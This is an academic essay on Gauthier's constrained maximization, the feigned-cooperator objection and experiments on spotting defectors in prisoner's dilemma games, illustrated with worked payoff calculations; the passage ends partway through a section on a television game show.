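# Feigned and Genuine Cooperation: When Sincere Commitment Is Rational

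## Gauthier's argument that it pays to be a cooperator

In the theory of rational choice, the compliance problem is the question of why a self-interested agent should carry out its side of an agreement when breaking it would benefit the agent more. It is separate from the bargaining problem, which concerns the terms the parties should agree on. One reason to comply is that people and companies known for keeping agreements attract more and better offers. An old question is whether an agent has to be reliable to get those offers or only has to seem reliable. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon asks Socrates what reason a man would have to be just if a magic ring made him invisible.

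In the 17th century, Thomas Hobbes framed the problem in terms of contracts. The Fool, a character in his *Leviathan*, grants that covenants exist and that breaking them is unjust, but doubts that it is against reason to break one when there is something to gain. Hobbes's answer was political. He relied on a sovereign strong enough to punish anyone who broke a covenant. According to *David Gauthier’s Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006), the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier wanted to give the Fool a moral answer instead. He argued that people who reasoned well about their own interests would come to keep their agreements without a sovereign to enforce them. Gauthier makes this argument mainly in the chapter on compliance in *Morals by agreement* (1986), and most later writing on feigned and genuine cooperation starts from it.

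### The prisoner's dilemma

Gauthier works with the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised in 1950. The name comes from a story the mathematician Albert Tucker used to describe it. A prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and promises each that he will go free if he confesses and the other stays silent. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

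The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) has a gentler version with the same structure. Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one. Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each must decide whether to hand over the cap or keep it, and neither can make the decision depend on what the other does. Say that each values the cap already in hand at 1/3 and the other's cap at 2/3, so that having both is worth 1 and having neither is worth 0. The payoffs, Bill's first, are then:

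| | Rose hands hers over | Rose keeps hers |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill hands his over** | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| **Bill keeps his** | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

Handing over the cap is cooperating, which means doing one's part in a mutually beneficial arrangement. Keeping it is defecting, which means taking whatever benefit the other provides without doing one's part. If Rose cooperates, Bill gets 2/3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If she defects, he gets 0 by cooperating and 1/3 by defecting. Either way he is 1/3 better off keeping his cap, and he can work this out without knowing anything about Rose. She can reason the same way about him, so they both keep their caps and get 1/3 each, although a swap would have given them 2/3 each.

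Letting them talk first does not help. They would readily agree to swap, but each would then have the same reason as before to keep the cap. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, specifies what the game excludes. Neither party can make itself physically unable to defect, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. There is also no penalty or affection between the two large enough to give cooperating the higher payoff.

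Bill and Rose also have no future trades to consider. If they traded caps every week with no foreseeable end, Bill might cooperate today so that Rose would cooperate next time, and the Fool would have little to object to. Gauthier wants a stronger result, a reason to cooperate in a single encounter with no follow-up.

### From acts to dispositions

Gauthier keeps the payoffs the same but evaluates dispositions instead of individual acts. A disposition is a settled tendency to choose in a certain way, which other people may be able to detect in advance. He asks which disposition it is best to have before any particular trade comes up. A straightforward maximizer always takes the act that is best for itself at the moment of choice, so it keeps a promise only when doing so benefits it most. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, even when defecting would benefit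 it more, and defects against everyone else.

The first version of the argument supposes that agents are transparent, meaning that everyone can read everyone else's disposition perfectly. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Nobody will give a straightforward maximizer a cap, because everybody can see that it will give nothing back, so it gets 1/3 in every meeting. A constrained maximizer defects against straightforward maximizers and also gets 1/3 from those meetings, but it gets 2/3 when it meets another constrained maximizer, which happens in a fraction r of its meetings. Its average is therefore 1/3 + r/3, which is more than 1/3 whenever there is at least one other constrained maximizer to meet. If half the population are constrained maximizers, the average is 1/2.

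The obvious objection applies the dominance argument to dispositions instead of actions. If the others are going to cooperate with me, I do better with a disposition to defect, and if they are not, I do no worse with it, so I should be a straightforward maximizer. Sobel, in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes Gauthier as setting this sort of argument for straight maximization against his own. Gauthier rejects the objection because it treats the others' conduct as independent of my disposition, which is plainly false among transparent agents. Rose decides whether to hand over her cap by reading Bill's disposition, so Bill changes what she does by changing his disposition.

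A constrained maximizer comes out ahead because others let it into trades from which they exclude a straightforward maximizer. Within any given trade, it never does better than a straightforward maximizer and sometimes does worse. With the same willing partner, for example, the straightforward maximizer gets 1 and the constrained maximizer gets 2/3. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, explains the advantage without assuming perfect transparency: really being a constrained maximizer makes others more likely to believe that one is, and those believed to be constrained maximizers have more opportunities to benefit from cooperation.

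### Cooperation on condition

On Gauthier's full definition, a constrained maximizer must be willing to act on a joint strategy if everyone's doing so would be good for it and close to fair. It actually acts on that strategy only if it expects to do better than it would if nobody cooperated. In a symmetrical case like the caps, the fair joint strategy is the swap.

Suppose Rose thinks there is a chance x that Bill will hand over his cap. If she cooperates, she can expect 2x/3. If nobody cooperated, she would get 1/3. So she cooperates when x is above one half and keeps her cap when it is below. She is a constrained maximizer because she compares cooperating with universal non-cooperation. A straightforward maximizer would compare it with defecting against this same Bill, which brings 1/3 + 2x/3. That is always 1/3 more than cooperating brings, so Rose knowingly gives up 1/3 each time she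 cooperates.

A constrained maximizer cooperates only with people she expects to cooperate, and this condition protects her. Among straightforward maximizers she never cooperates, so she never suffers for her disposition, and her behaviour looks the same as theirs. But the condition also makes cooperation fragile. Uzan-Milofsky imagines athletes who agree before a race not to take steroids. If one runner comes to suspect a rival, and guesses that the others have suspicions too, a constrained maximizer's own principles may entitle him to take the drug. The example also shows that defectors can be hard to exclude. A trader can refuse to deal with a known cheat and go on trading with everyone else, but the runner cannot stay clean against his honest competitors while doping against the dishonest one. Where many parties share one benefit, such as a road or a lighthouse, they need a way to keep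 defectors out, and doing so uses up some of the gains from cooperation. Uzan-Milofsky fairly complains that Gauthier mentions this requirement but does little with it.

Constrained maximization also faces a logical problem, even between two transparent agents. Suppose Bill will cooperate if and only if he expects Rose to, Rose will cooperate if and only if she expects Bill to, and both know this. These facts don't settle whether either will cooperate. As Mintoff puts it, each may be waiting for the other to make the first move. One solution is to redefine a constrained maximizer as an agent that cooperates with whomever it believes to be a constrained maximizer, but this definition is circular, so nobody can tell from it what to look for. Mintoff discusses a better solution by the philosopher Richmond Campbell, which identifies cooperators by their readiness to return cooperation when the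 other party has already moved. A constrained maximizer is then an agent that has this trait and cooperates with all and only those in whom it detects the trait. The philosopher Peter Danielson approached the problem by building agents as computer programs able to read one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Danielson wrote an approximation to constrained maximization that cooperates with its own copy and defects against unconditional defectors. The idea is therefore coherent enough to program, though it has to be defined carefully.

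### When others can read an agent only in part

Nobody's dispositions are fully transparent to others. Uzan-Milofsky reports that Gauthier adopted a weaker assumption after the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out how much the early version of the argument relied on perfect recognition. Gauthier then assumed that agents are translucent, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty. An opaque agent is one whom others cannot read at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals because they often have to deliberate in public before they act.

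When agents are translucent, constrained maximizers can make two kinds of mistake. They may fail to recognise each other and miss a trade, or they may take a straightforward maximizer for one of themselves and lose a cap. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one misreads it, cooperates, and gets nothing. Agents meet at random, and r is again the share of constrained maximizers. In every other case both parties defect and get 1/3, so it is enough to count departures from 1/3.

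A constrained maximizer meets its own kind with probability r, and with probability p the meeting brings it 2/3 instead of 1/3, a gain of 1/3. It meets a straightforward maximizer with probability 1 − r, and with probability q it then falls from 1/3 to 0. Its expected payoff is

1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A straightforward maximizer can gain only by exploiting someone. It meets a constrained maximizer with probability r, gets away with it with probability q, and then has 1 instead of 1/3, a gain of 2/3. Its expected payoff is

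1/3 + 2rq/3.

The first exceeds the second when rp − (1 − r)q is greater than 2rq, which is to say when rp is greater than (1 + r)q. Dividing both sides by rq gives the condition

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

If half the agents in a population are constrained maximizers, who recognise each other four times in five and mistake a straightforward maximizer for a cooperator one time in five, then r = 0.5, p = 0.8 and q = 0.2. The condition requires p/q to be greater than 3, and here it is 4. The constrained maximizer expects 1/3 + 0.4/3 − 0.1/3, or about 0.43, which is slightly more than the straightforward maximizer's 1/3 + 0.2/3, or 0.40.

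The advantage of constrained maximizers depends heavily on how common they are. If their share falls to one fifth while their powers of recognition stay the same, what they gain from one another exactly cancels what they lose to the rest. They then average 1/3, while straightforward maximizers average 0.36. With p/q at 4, the two strategies break even when one third of the population are constrained maximizers. If only one agent in ten is a constrained maximizer, the ratio has to exceed 11 for constrained maximization to pay, and even where nearly everyone is, it has to exceed 2. Uzan-Milofsky describes the same pattern, saying that constrained maximizers can tolerate some exploitation when they are numerous but must recognise each other almost without fail when they are few. The argument therefore explains why someone should remain a cooperator in a cooperative society better than it explains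 why anyone should have been among the first.

Much depends on the stakes as well. Write T for the payoff of defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. The same steps then give

p/q > (T − P)/(R − P) + [(1 − r)/r] × (P − S)/(R − P).

With the cap payoffs this reduces to 1 + 1/r. If the payoff for defecting alone rises from 1 to 2 and the others stay the same, the ratio in the half-and-half population must exceed 6 instead of 3, and the recognition rates that made cooperation worthwhile before are no longer good enough. Constrained maximization remains the better disposition for an agent facing one very large temptation only if observers are much harder to fool.

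Gauthier's model supposes that when two constrained maximizers fail to recognise each other, both defect. In practice, one might recognise the other without being recognised, and so cooperate while the other mistakenly defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds such accidents to the model. With the cap payoffs, they do constrained maximizers as a group no harm compared with mutual defection, since one party loses 1/3 and the other gains 2/3. The values of p and q matter more. Gauthier holds that people have reason to get better at spotting dispositions, and any improvement helps the constrained maximizer. But only experiments can settle whether people are in fact much better than chance at it, and Uzan-Milofsky notes that Gauthier offers little on this point.

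### The dispositions in the comparison

The argument holds r fixed while the agent chooses a disposition, and several critics have focused on this. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, a lecture given while the book was in preparation, Gauthier (1983) distinguished parametric choice, in which the agent treats its surroundings as fixed, from strategic choice, in which the agent must take account of others who are taking account of it. On Gauthier's account, handing over a cap is a strategic choice, but he treats the choice of a disposition as parametric, as though everyone else had already chosen theirs. Mintoff calls this inconsistent. Gauthier says in the book that talk of choosing a disposition is only a device for showing which disposition it is best to have. Mintoff replies that the same problem arises again, because if others' dispositions can change while one is choosing, it is odd to hold them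 fixed when asking which is best to have.

Franssen reaches a similar conclusion on mathematical grounds. The argument works for a single actor entering a population of people who follow fixed rules, but it fails as an account of what rational agents would choose together. This weakens Gauthier's larger attempt to derive morality from rational choice, but does less damage to the narrower claim. Someone joining an established trade, where the other traders' habits are already set, faces a fixed r and can calculate whether being a cooperator is worthwhile.

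Another doubt concerns the inference from rational dispositions to rational acts, since a disposition may be worth having and still call for an act that is irrational when the moment comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry raises a related worry about transparency. If others can see only the agent's present intention, they have no reason to rely on it when the agent would profit by dropping it, so they need to detect something the agent will not drop.

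The comparison also covers only two dispositions, constrained and straightforward maximization. Mintoff observes that, even if the rest of it is right, it shows only that constrained maximization is the better of the two, not that it is the best disposition available. One competitor comes from Danielson's programs, a strategy he calls reciprocal cooperation, which cooperates only where that is necessary to win the other party's cooperation. It does as well as constrained maximization against itself, constrained maximizers and unconditional defectors, and better against unconditional cooperators, whose caps it takes without giving anything in return.

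Gauthier's answer to the Fool also omits deliberate deception, which bears directly on whether the answer succeeds. Parfit (2001) remarks that appearing trustworthy while really being prudent would be better than being trustworthy, and Sayre-McCord (1989), in *Deception and Reasons to Be Moral*, considers an agent who sets out to do this. The straightforward maximizer in the worked example above goes undetected by a constrained maximizer one time in five without even trying to be convincing.

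## The feigned cooperator: Sayre-McCord's objection

A feigned cooperator is a straightforward maximizer who tries to pass as a constrained one. Sayre-McCord raised the problem that such agents pose for Gauthier's *Morals by agreement* (1986) in a 1989 paper in the *American Philosophical Quarterly*. Rosas (2013), in *Rationality and Deceit*, takes two points from the paper. The first is that an agent who cultivates a reputation for morality only for its benefits is deceiving people. The second is that self-interested agents have an opportunity for deceit when agents are translucent, which Gauthier does not properly take into account.

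The objection starts from Gauthier's own account of why constrained maximization pays, and takes five steps:

1. A constrained maximizer does better than a straightforward maximizer only because others let it into more trades.
2. Others decide whom to let in by what they believe about a person's disposition.
3. So the benefit comes from their believing that one is a constrained maximizer. Actually being one helps only so far as it produces the belief.
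4. An agent who produces the same belief without the disposition gets into the same trades. Once in, it can cooperate or defect, whichever is better for it, while a constrained maximizer has to cooperate.
5. A feigned cooperator therefore does at least as well as a genuine one in every trade and better in some, so a self-interested agent has reason to seem cooperative and no reason to be so.

### The ring, the Fool and the knave

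Plato had already described this agent in the story of the magic ring, where Glaucon argues that a just man and an unjust man would behave identically if each had such a ring. Moehler makes the same point in modern terms in *Contractarianism*, saying that agents who need not fear social sanctions will take the benefits of cooperation and leave the burdens to others. But to cheat Rose in the cap trade, Bill needs to hide his plan before she acts. A ring that hides actions would not help him, since she will soon notice that she has no cap. Glaucon comes closer to this case a little later, when he describes the perfectly unjust man as having the greatest reputation for justice.

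Hobbes's Fool also depends on other people's good faith. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili 2021) sets out Gauthier's reading, on which the Fool thinks it can be rational to enter an agreement that he would not keep, provided that it is rational for the others to keep it. Gauthier answers that the Fool is not really agreeing to cooperate, because cooperating means acting on a joint strategy and the Fool acts on an individual one throughout. Gauthier may be right about the meaning of the word, but the Fool only needs Rose to believe that he has agreed.

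Hobbes's own reply in *Leviathan* is more practical. He argues that a man who breaks his covenants can remain in society only through other men's errors, which he cannot reasonably rely on. Rosas objects that this reply works only if the Fool cannot deceive people, since a competent deceiver can rely on errors he causes himself.

David Hume's "sensible knave", in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), is more careful. He accepts that honesty is the best general policy, follows it nearly all the time, and takes advantage of the exceptions. Hume says that a man whose heart does not rebel at such maxims has lost a considerable motive to virtue, but he does not accuse the knave of bad reasoning. Rosas takes this as a concession that the knave is rational and lacks only a basic motive for justice. Gauthier disagrees, saying that a person with the right disposition is unable to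 exploit the exceptions and correctly judges it irrational to do so. This accurately describes a constrained maximizer, but it does not answer the knave's question of why he should become one.

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit recalls that in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he raised the same objection to an early version of Gauthier's argument. Rosas finds the same kind of argument in a 1977 article by the philosopher Mary Gibson. So Gauthier knew of the objection when he wrote his book, and had a reply.

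### When a disguise is worth its cost

In game theory, one strategy dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other players do, and better in at least one case. Feigned cooperation seems to dominate sincere cooperation. If Rose takes Bill for a constrained maximizer, he gets 1 by keeping his cap and 2/3 by handing it over. If she does not, she keeps her own cap, and he can get at most 1/3 either way.

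But this comparison holds Rose's belief about Bill fixed while changing whether he is genuine. If Bill is more likely to convince her when he is genuine than when he is feigning, the argument fails for the same reason as the dominance argument for straightforward maximization that Gauthier rejects. Feigned cooperation dominates only if an agent who lacks the disposition can appear to have it just as reliably and without any added disadvantage.

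The idea that a feigned cooperator can do everything a genuine one can, and more, has a similar gap. Extra options are usually harmless, since an agent can ignore unwanted ones, but they can be harmful when other people see them and respond. As long as Bill is free to defect, he cannot truthfully show Rose that he has given up that freedom.

According to Esmaeili, Gauthier first answers the worry about a straightforward maximizer in disguise by supposing that everyone is transparent, so that disguise is impossible. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, notes that an agent would still most prefer to defect while the other party trusts it. Transparency only makes that outcome unavailable. Any perfect detector of intentions, like the one in Kavka's toxin puzzle, would have the same effect.

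Gauthier relies on translucency when his argument turns to people as they are. According to Parfit, Gauthier replied that people negotiating an agreement would sometimes be unable to conceal their true intentions, and that on balance they would do better to be trustworthy. Sayre-McCord doubted that people are translucent enough for this. The philosopher Celeste Friend later added that people often become easier to read as others come to trust them, in which case translucency cannot explain how the trust began.

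How often is "sometimes"? The cap example can supply a rough answer. The calculation that follows is an illustration and not a result from the literature. Suppose that a feigned cooperator who meets a constrained maximizer passes as genuine with probability s, and that keeping up the appearance costs c per meeting, in the same units as the caps. As before, r is the share of constrained maximizers. Each success lifts the feigned cooperator from 1/3 to 1, so its expected payoff is

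1/3 + r × s × (2/3) − c.

This is the straightforward maximizer's payoff in Gauthier's model with s in place of q, less the cost of the disguise.

In the earlier population, with r at 0.5, p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, a genuine cooperator expects about 0.43. A feigned cooperator expects 1/3 + s/3 − c, which is more than that when

s > 0.3 + 3c.

So a disguise that takes nothing from the feigner's payoff need work only 30% of the time. One that takes 0.1 per meeting must work 60% of the time, and one that takes more than about 0.23 is not worth having even if it never fails. A disguise that takes nothing and is as convincing as sincere commitment (s = 0.8) yields a payoff of 0.60.

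The bar is low because a successful deception gains Bill twice as much as a successful swap, 2/3 instead of 1/3. For any population, the condition is

s > [rp − (1 − r)q + 3c] / 2r.

If the disguise is free, the right-hand side is at most p/2, so others need to accept the feigned cooperator only half as often as they recognise the genuine one.

A disguise can work even less often and still be worthwhile if the payoff from defecting alone is higher. If that payoff is 2 instead of 1, a free disguise beats genuine cooperation when it works just 12% of the time. A straightforward maximizer without a disguise already goes undetected more often than that.

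Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, model the risk of exposure differently. Their players intend to cooperate, and each believes that if it decides to deviate, another player will detect this with probability α and defect in response. They find that this assumption is enough to explain several regularities in behavior in social dilemma experiments. In the caps example, if Rose is certain to cooperate unless she detects a deviation, Bill can expect 2/3 from sticking to the swap and 1 − 2α/3 from deviating. He should stick to it if α is at least one half. Deviating is now better only if his disguise works more than half the time, because honest Bill no longer risks being misread by Rose.

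Since α is a belief, Bill may cooperate because he thinks he is easier to read than he is. Rose can also be wrong about how well she judges character, and any overconfidence helps the feigned cooperator. Heath (1996) argues in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* that Gauthier's choice problem has a solution only if it is common knowledge how well each player can detect dispositions. Strangers are unlikely to have this common knowledge.

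s can also differ from person to person. In the example, a person who can fool others 70% of the time without giving anything up expects 0.57 from feigning, while a poor liar who manages it 25% of the time does better to be genuine. Parfit makes a similar point about Gauthier's standard of rationality, on which a disposition is rational if no humanly possible one would make the agent's life go better. Some people can surely seem trustworthy while being straightforwardly self-interested, so by that standard being trustworthy would count as irrational even for people who cannot deceive anyone and have no better disposition available. Gauthier could instead ask what is possible for each person, but then his argument gives good liars no reason to be honest.

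### Keeping up the pretence

The cost c includes the effort of pretending, but a feigned cooperator also has to remember what it has told to whom and pass up small gains that would spoil a larger one later. Hume makes a similar point about his knaves, who mean to cheat in moderation and in secret but give in to a tempting opportunity and lose their reputation entirely.

Rosas reports that economist Robert Frank and philosopher Richard Joyce both see social emotions as a remedy for imperfect rationality. In their view, people give too much weight to immediate rewards, and without feelings such as guilt they would cheat even when honesty served them better in the long run. If so, an agent without those feelings would struggle to be as patient as feigning cooperation requires. But this affects only a deceiver with a reputation to maintain, and it doesn't protect someone who meets him once.

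In repeated dealings, moreover, feigning cooperation can itself benefit the pretender. Suppose Bill and Rose swap caps every week, each with a new pair, and each copies what the other did the week before, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. Bill knows, but Rose does not, that he will leave town after the tenth week. If he swaps every time, he collects 6.67 in total. If he cheats in the first week and they both keep their caps from then on, he collects 4. If he swaps for nine weeks and cheats in the tenth, he collects 7, and each of the nine honest trades that make up his pretence is good for him anyway.

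McClennen observes that constrained and straightforward maximizers can both be expected to play tit-for-tat in repeated games and to differ only in the last round. Bill's nine weeks of good conduct are therefore no evidence of which he is. They would be evidence if, in one of those weeks, he could have gained more by cheating than the rest of the series was worth to him. Rosas describes the same case, in which an experienced cheater plans the last round beforehand and then disappears.

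This kind of case matters to Sayre-McCord's objection because Heath lists him among many interpreters who take Gauthier's translucency argument to assume interaction over several stages. Heath's own model uses no special dispositions. His agent cooperates conditionally and defects only when doing so will not make others less likely to cooperate. This agent, who is very nearly Hume's knave, will behave well as long as others can see what it does, but has no reason in the model to do so once they cannot.

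A different risk is that the pretence becomes real. Aristotle held in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people become just by doing just things, and someone who acts the cooperator for years may find that he can no longer bring himself to cheat. For the feigned cooperator this is a modest loss. Suppose that in half the cases where Bill has won a partner's trust, he hands over his cap out of habit. A free disguise then has to work 40% of the time to beat genuine cooperation, up from 30%. If he hands it over every time, he has become a cooperator, at least towards people who trust him, and no longer has anything to hide. The risk gives a committed egoist a reason not to practise too much, but it gives others little reason to trust him in the meantime.

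Self-deception could help the deceiver. The biologist Richard Alexander, drawing on Robert Trivers, argued in *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987) that conscious deceivers give themselves away too often, and that natural selection therefore made people deceive themselves first. On this view, at least outside the family, people sincerely believe that they care about others for those others' sake, but still cheat whenever they can do so undetected. If Alexander were right, s could be high and c close to zero, because the feigned cooperator would be unaware of pretending and Rose could find no signs of insincerity.

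Rosas thinks Alexander's theory contradicts itself. It requires that people valued fairness in their partners before self-deception evolved, since otherwise seeming fair would have been pointless. But Alexander also explains the value people place on fairness as a product of self-deception. The criticism applies to self-deception as an account of where moral values come from. In a society that already values fairness, some people could still deceive others better because they have deceived themselves. Rosas allows that the theory may work as an explanation of self-deception.

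### When many agents feign

So far only one agent has feigned cooperation, and the constrained maximizers have kept trusting appearances. Suppose instead that every straightforward maximizer can use a disguise that works 60% of the time and lowers the user's payoff by 0.05 per meeting. Constrained maximizers still recognise each other four times in five and still make up half the population, except in the last row of the table. The second column shows how often a constrained maximizer who hands over her cap gets one back.

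| Who feigns | Caps returned | Constrained maximizer's payoff | Feigned cooperator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80% | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Half the straightforward maximizers | 67% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| All the straightforward maximizers | 57% | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All of them, with constrained maximizers down to two fifths | 47% | 0.32 | 0.44 |

Feigned cooperators lose nothing when others join them, because the whole loss falls on constrained maximizers. No feigned cooperator therefore has a reason to hold back to preserve trust. An undisguised straightforward maximizer gets 0.40 in the first three rows, so by the third row constrained maximizers would do better to give up their constraint, and some presumably will.

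Once constrained maximizers' share has fallen to two fifths, they get a cap back for fewer than half of the caps they hand over. A constrained maximizer cooperates only when she thinks her partner is more likely than not to do the same, so if she knows these figures, she keeps her cap. Trade then stops, and everybody gets 1/3, except anyone still using a disguise, which reduces the payoff to 0.28.

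Rosas reaches a similar result with a thought experiment about a population of only rational egoists. While they are transparent, they cooperate, because each can see that a plan to defect would make the others defect too. He calls this a perfect imitation of a moral world. Then they become translucent. At first they misread each other only by accident, but they soon benefit from causing errors deliberately, by faking the signs of an intention to cooperate. As the fakes improve, the chance of reading an intention correctly falls to the level of a guess and then below it. It then no longer makes sense to cooperate with those who look cooperative, and once cooperation ends, deceit has no purpose either.

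The collapse need not be permanent. Once nobody feigns cooperation, a cooperative appearance is again evidence of a cooperative disposition, and any remaining constrained maximizers could resume trading. A population might repeat this cycle many times.

The collapse also assumes that people get better at deceiving without getting better at detecting deception. Gauthier, as Esmaeili quotes him, calls it irrational not to cultivate the ability to tell sincerity from insincerity. The table partly supports him. If the constrained maximizers in its third row could cut the disguise's success rate from 60% to 40%, feigned cooperators would expect 0.42 and genuine ones 0.40, and slightly better detection would put the genuine ones ahead. But feigned cooperators have the same incentive to improve, and neither Gauthier nor Rosas gives a reason to expect either side to stay ahead.

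### Whether self-interest can rule out deceit

Gauthier later stopped relying on translucency. According to Parfit, he gave up the claim that people cannot deceive others and argued that feigning would still be worse for the feigner. He suggested that the overall benefits of being able to promise sincerely could reasonably be expected to outweigh the losses from keeping promises that one could have safely broken.

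Parfit asks what those benefits would be. If Bill can get away with insincerity, a sincere promise gets him nothing from Rose that an insincere one would not. Sincerity could still bring the peace of mind and good conscience that Hume appealed to, but Parfit finds these insufficient for Gauthier's purposes. Gauthier also noted that a generally trustworthy person can still make an occasional insincere promise. In Parfit's view, this only limits the disadvantages of trustworthiness and does not show that it has any benefit. He concludes that the argument needs the assumption Gauthier had abandoned, that people could not rationally hope to deceive one another.

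Gauthier could say instead that promise-breakers are always found out afterwards. Parfit replies that this would give up what was new in Gauthier's view and return to the ancient claim that honesty is the best policy. The knave already accepts that claim as a rule with exceptions.

Even a very good detector of insincerity would miss some people who later break their agreements. Parfit mentions people who fully intend to keep an agreement when they make it, and so have no deceitful plan to detect, but break it later. Someone might insist that such people were never truly trustworthy. Parfit answers that they appeared trustworthy, which is all that matters for Gauthier's purposes.

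Rosas concludes from the case against Gauthier that self-interest alone cannot rule out deceit. Deceiving others is a rational option for agents who care about other people only as a means to their own ends. It is ruled out only for agents with a basic disposition to treat others as equals, because deceit contradicts their sense of fairness. He thinks that agents must have this disposition from the start, and that they cannot acquire it by reasoning about their own interests.

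The cap figures support a weaker claim. Where a free disguise works less than 30% of the time, a self-interested agent does have sufficient reason to be a genuine cooperator. Rosas is right that this reason disappears when the agent finds a better disguise or a less observant partner. It is less clear that only fairness could provide a lasting reason. Gauthier's constrained maximizer need not care about Rose, yet she still gives up the chance to cheat her partners. To exclude her, Rosas has to show that egoists would never acquire her disposition or would not keep it. He argues that they gain more from deceit, but whether they do again depends on s and c.

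Translucency still plays a role in Rosas's positive account. He adds to the population a substantial number of agents who are fair by character and do not fake. Because their signals are honest, others can learn the difference between genuine and false displays, and correct identifications become more common. Fair agents can then find each other and keep most of the gains of cooperation among themselves, while deceivers survive as parasites on a system of values that praises fairness. Rosas argues for this informally, without a simulation, and presents his account of how people came to value fairness as a hypothesis. The account requires that fair people can recognise one another by more than good behaviour, since a deceiver can behave well for as long as it suits him.

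## Experiments on whether people can spot a defector

To recognise one another by more than good behaviour, fair people need a sign that a deceiver cannot easily copy. In *Passions within Reason* (1988), Robert Frank argued that emotions provide one. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, explain his argument that feelings such as sympathy and gratitude make people generous even when generosity is not in their interest, and also produce expressions and gestures that are difficult to fake. On this account, someone who would feel bad about keeping Rose's cap looks different from someone who would not.

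The sign has to take more effort from a pretender than from a sincere person. Suppose a warm manner persuades Rose to trade. The trade is worth 1/3 to a constrained maximizer, who gives up her own cap, and 2/3 to a feigned cooperator, who keeps his. If the manner takes the same effort from both, any effort great enough to deter him outweighs what the trade is worth to her. The manner separates them only if the effort lowers her payoff by less than 1/3 and his by more than 2/3. A spontaneous expression of feeling might meet this condition, since someone who has the feeling shows it without effort, while a pretender has to learn to act.

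But pretenders may learn to fake the signal. Manson and colleagues point out that natural selection would favour any mutation that let defectors give the signal as easily as cooperators do. Frank expected people to put more effort into scrutinising others when cheats did them more harm. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* adds that a similar argument applies to the effort put into manipulation, so the abilities to detect and to manipulate may have evolved in an arms race, and either could be ahead. Frank's theory is therefore compatible with many rates of detection.

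### Predictions after a conversation

Frank tested the idea in 1993 with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, who later tried to replicate the experiment, describe its design in *We can see inside* (2016). Ninety-nine people met in groups of three strangers and talked for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. Each player also predicted what the other two would do, which gave 198 predictions. The payoffs were $3, $2, $1 and $0, three times those in the cap trade. In a larger series of these games, Frank and his colleagues let some groups exchange promises. In the conversations they taped, every player promised every partner to cooperate, yet more than a quarter of the choices in groups allowed to exchange promises were defections.

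The predictions in the 1993 experiment were right 11 percentage points more often than chance, but Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, dispute the definition of chance. Frank and his colleagues compared their participants with someone who guesses at random but says "cooperate" as often as the participants did. When most people cooperate, anyone can beat that guesser by saying "cooperate" every time. If three quarters of the players cooperate, this strategy is right 75% of the time and requires no insight. Belot and colleagues say the participants did no better than someone who always says "cooperate".

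They are right about accuracy, but a constrained maximizer needs people to predict cooperation more often for partners who cooperate than for partners who defect. An observer who trusts everybody may be accurate on average, but she accepts every defector and so has no protection. Sparks and colleagues use an odds ratio to measure how well players tell cooperators from defectors. It is the odds that a player predicts cooperation from a cooperator, divided by the odds that a player predicts it from a defector. A ratio of 1 means that the predictions are unrelated to the choices.

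Pooling the 1993 experiment with two replications by others and three of their own, they get an odds ratio of 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. Results varied a good deal between studies. The first of their own gave 0.90, which is no evidence of an ability to spot defectors, and the third gave 4.00. Players in the third study knew that their choices would be revealed, and without that study the pooled odds ratio is 1.99. The analysis leaves out players who openly said they would defect, whom their partners always believed. Leaving them out suits the question here because they were not feigning cooperation.

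Manson and colleagues had 105 students chat for ten minutes in groups of three strangers of the same sex before telling them they would play a prisoner's dilemma. The students cooperated in 66% of their choices. They guessed their partners' choices correctly 109 times out of 206, compared with 108 expected from random guessing. Other students who watched the conversations on video did little better. Two people watching the same video agreed no more often than chance, so pooling their opinions would not have helped. Four gestures that an earlier experiment had linked to selfish play, such as crossing the arms and touching the face, did not predict defection.

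This is surprising, because defectors who do not expect a game have no reason to put on an act. One explanation is that players based their guesses on their own choices. In 87% of cases, a player's guess about a partner matched the player's own choice towards that partner. After controlling for this, Manson and colleagues found that players expected *more* cooperation from partners who scored higher on a psychopathy questionnaire, perhaps because such people can be charming. They also note that when players know about the game and can discuss it, the task becomes recognising a lie rather than recognising a defector.

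### Promises on television

Laboratory games involve a few dollars, but Belot and colleagues used a Dutch television show in which the last two contestants each chose whether to share or grab a prize with a median value of €1,683. If both shared, they split it. If only one grabbed, that player took everything, and if both grabbed, neither got anything. In the 69 episodes, 43% of the players shared. The researchers showed episodes to 169 people, mostly students, and paid them for accurate estimates of the chance that each player would share.

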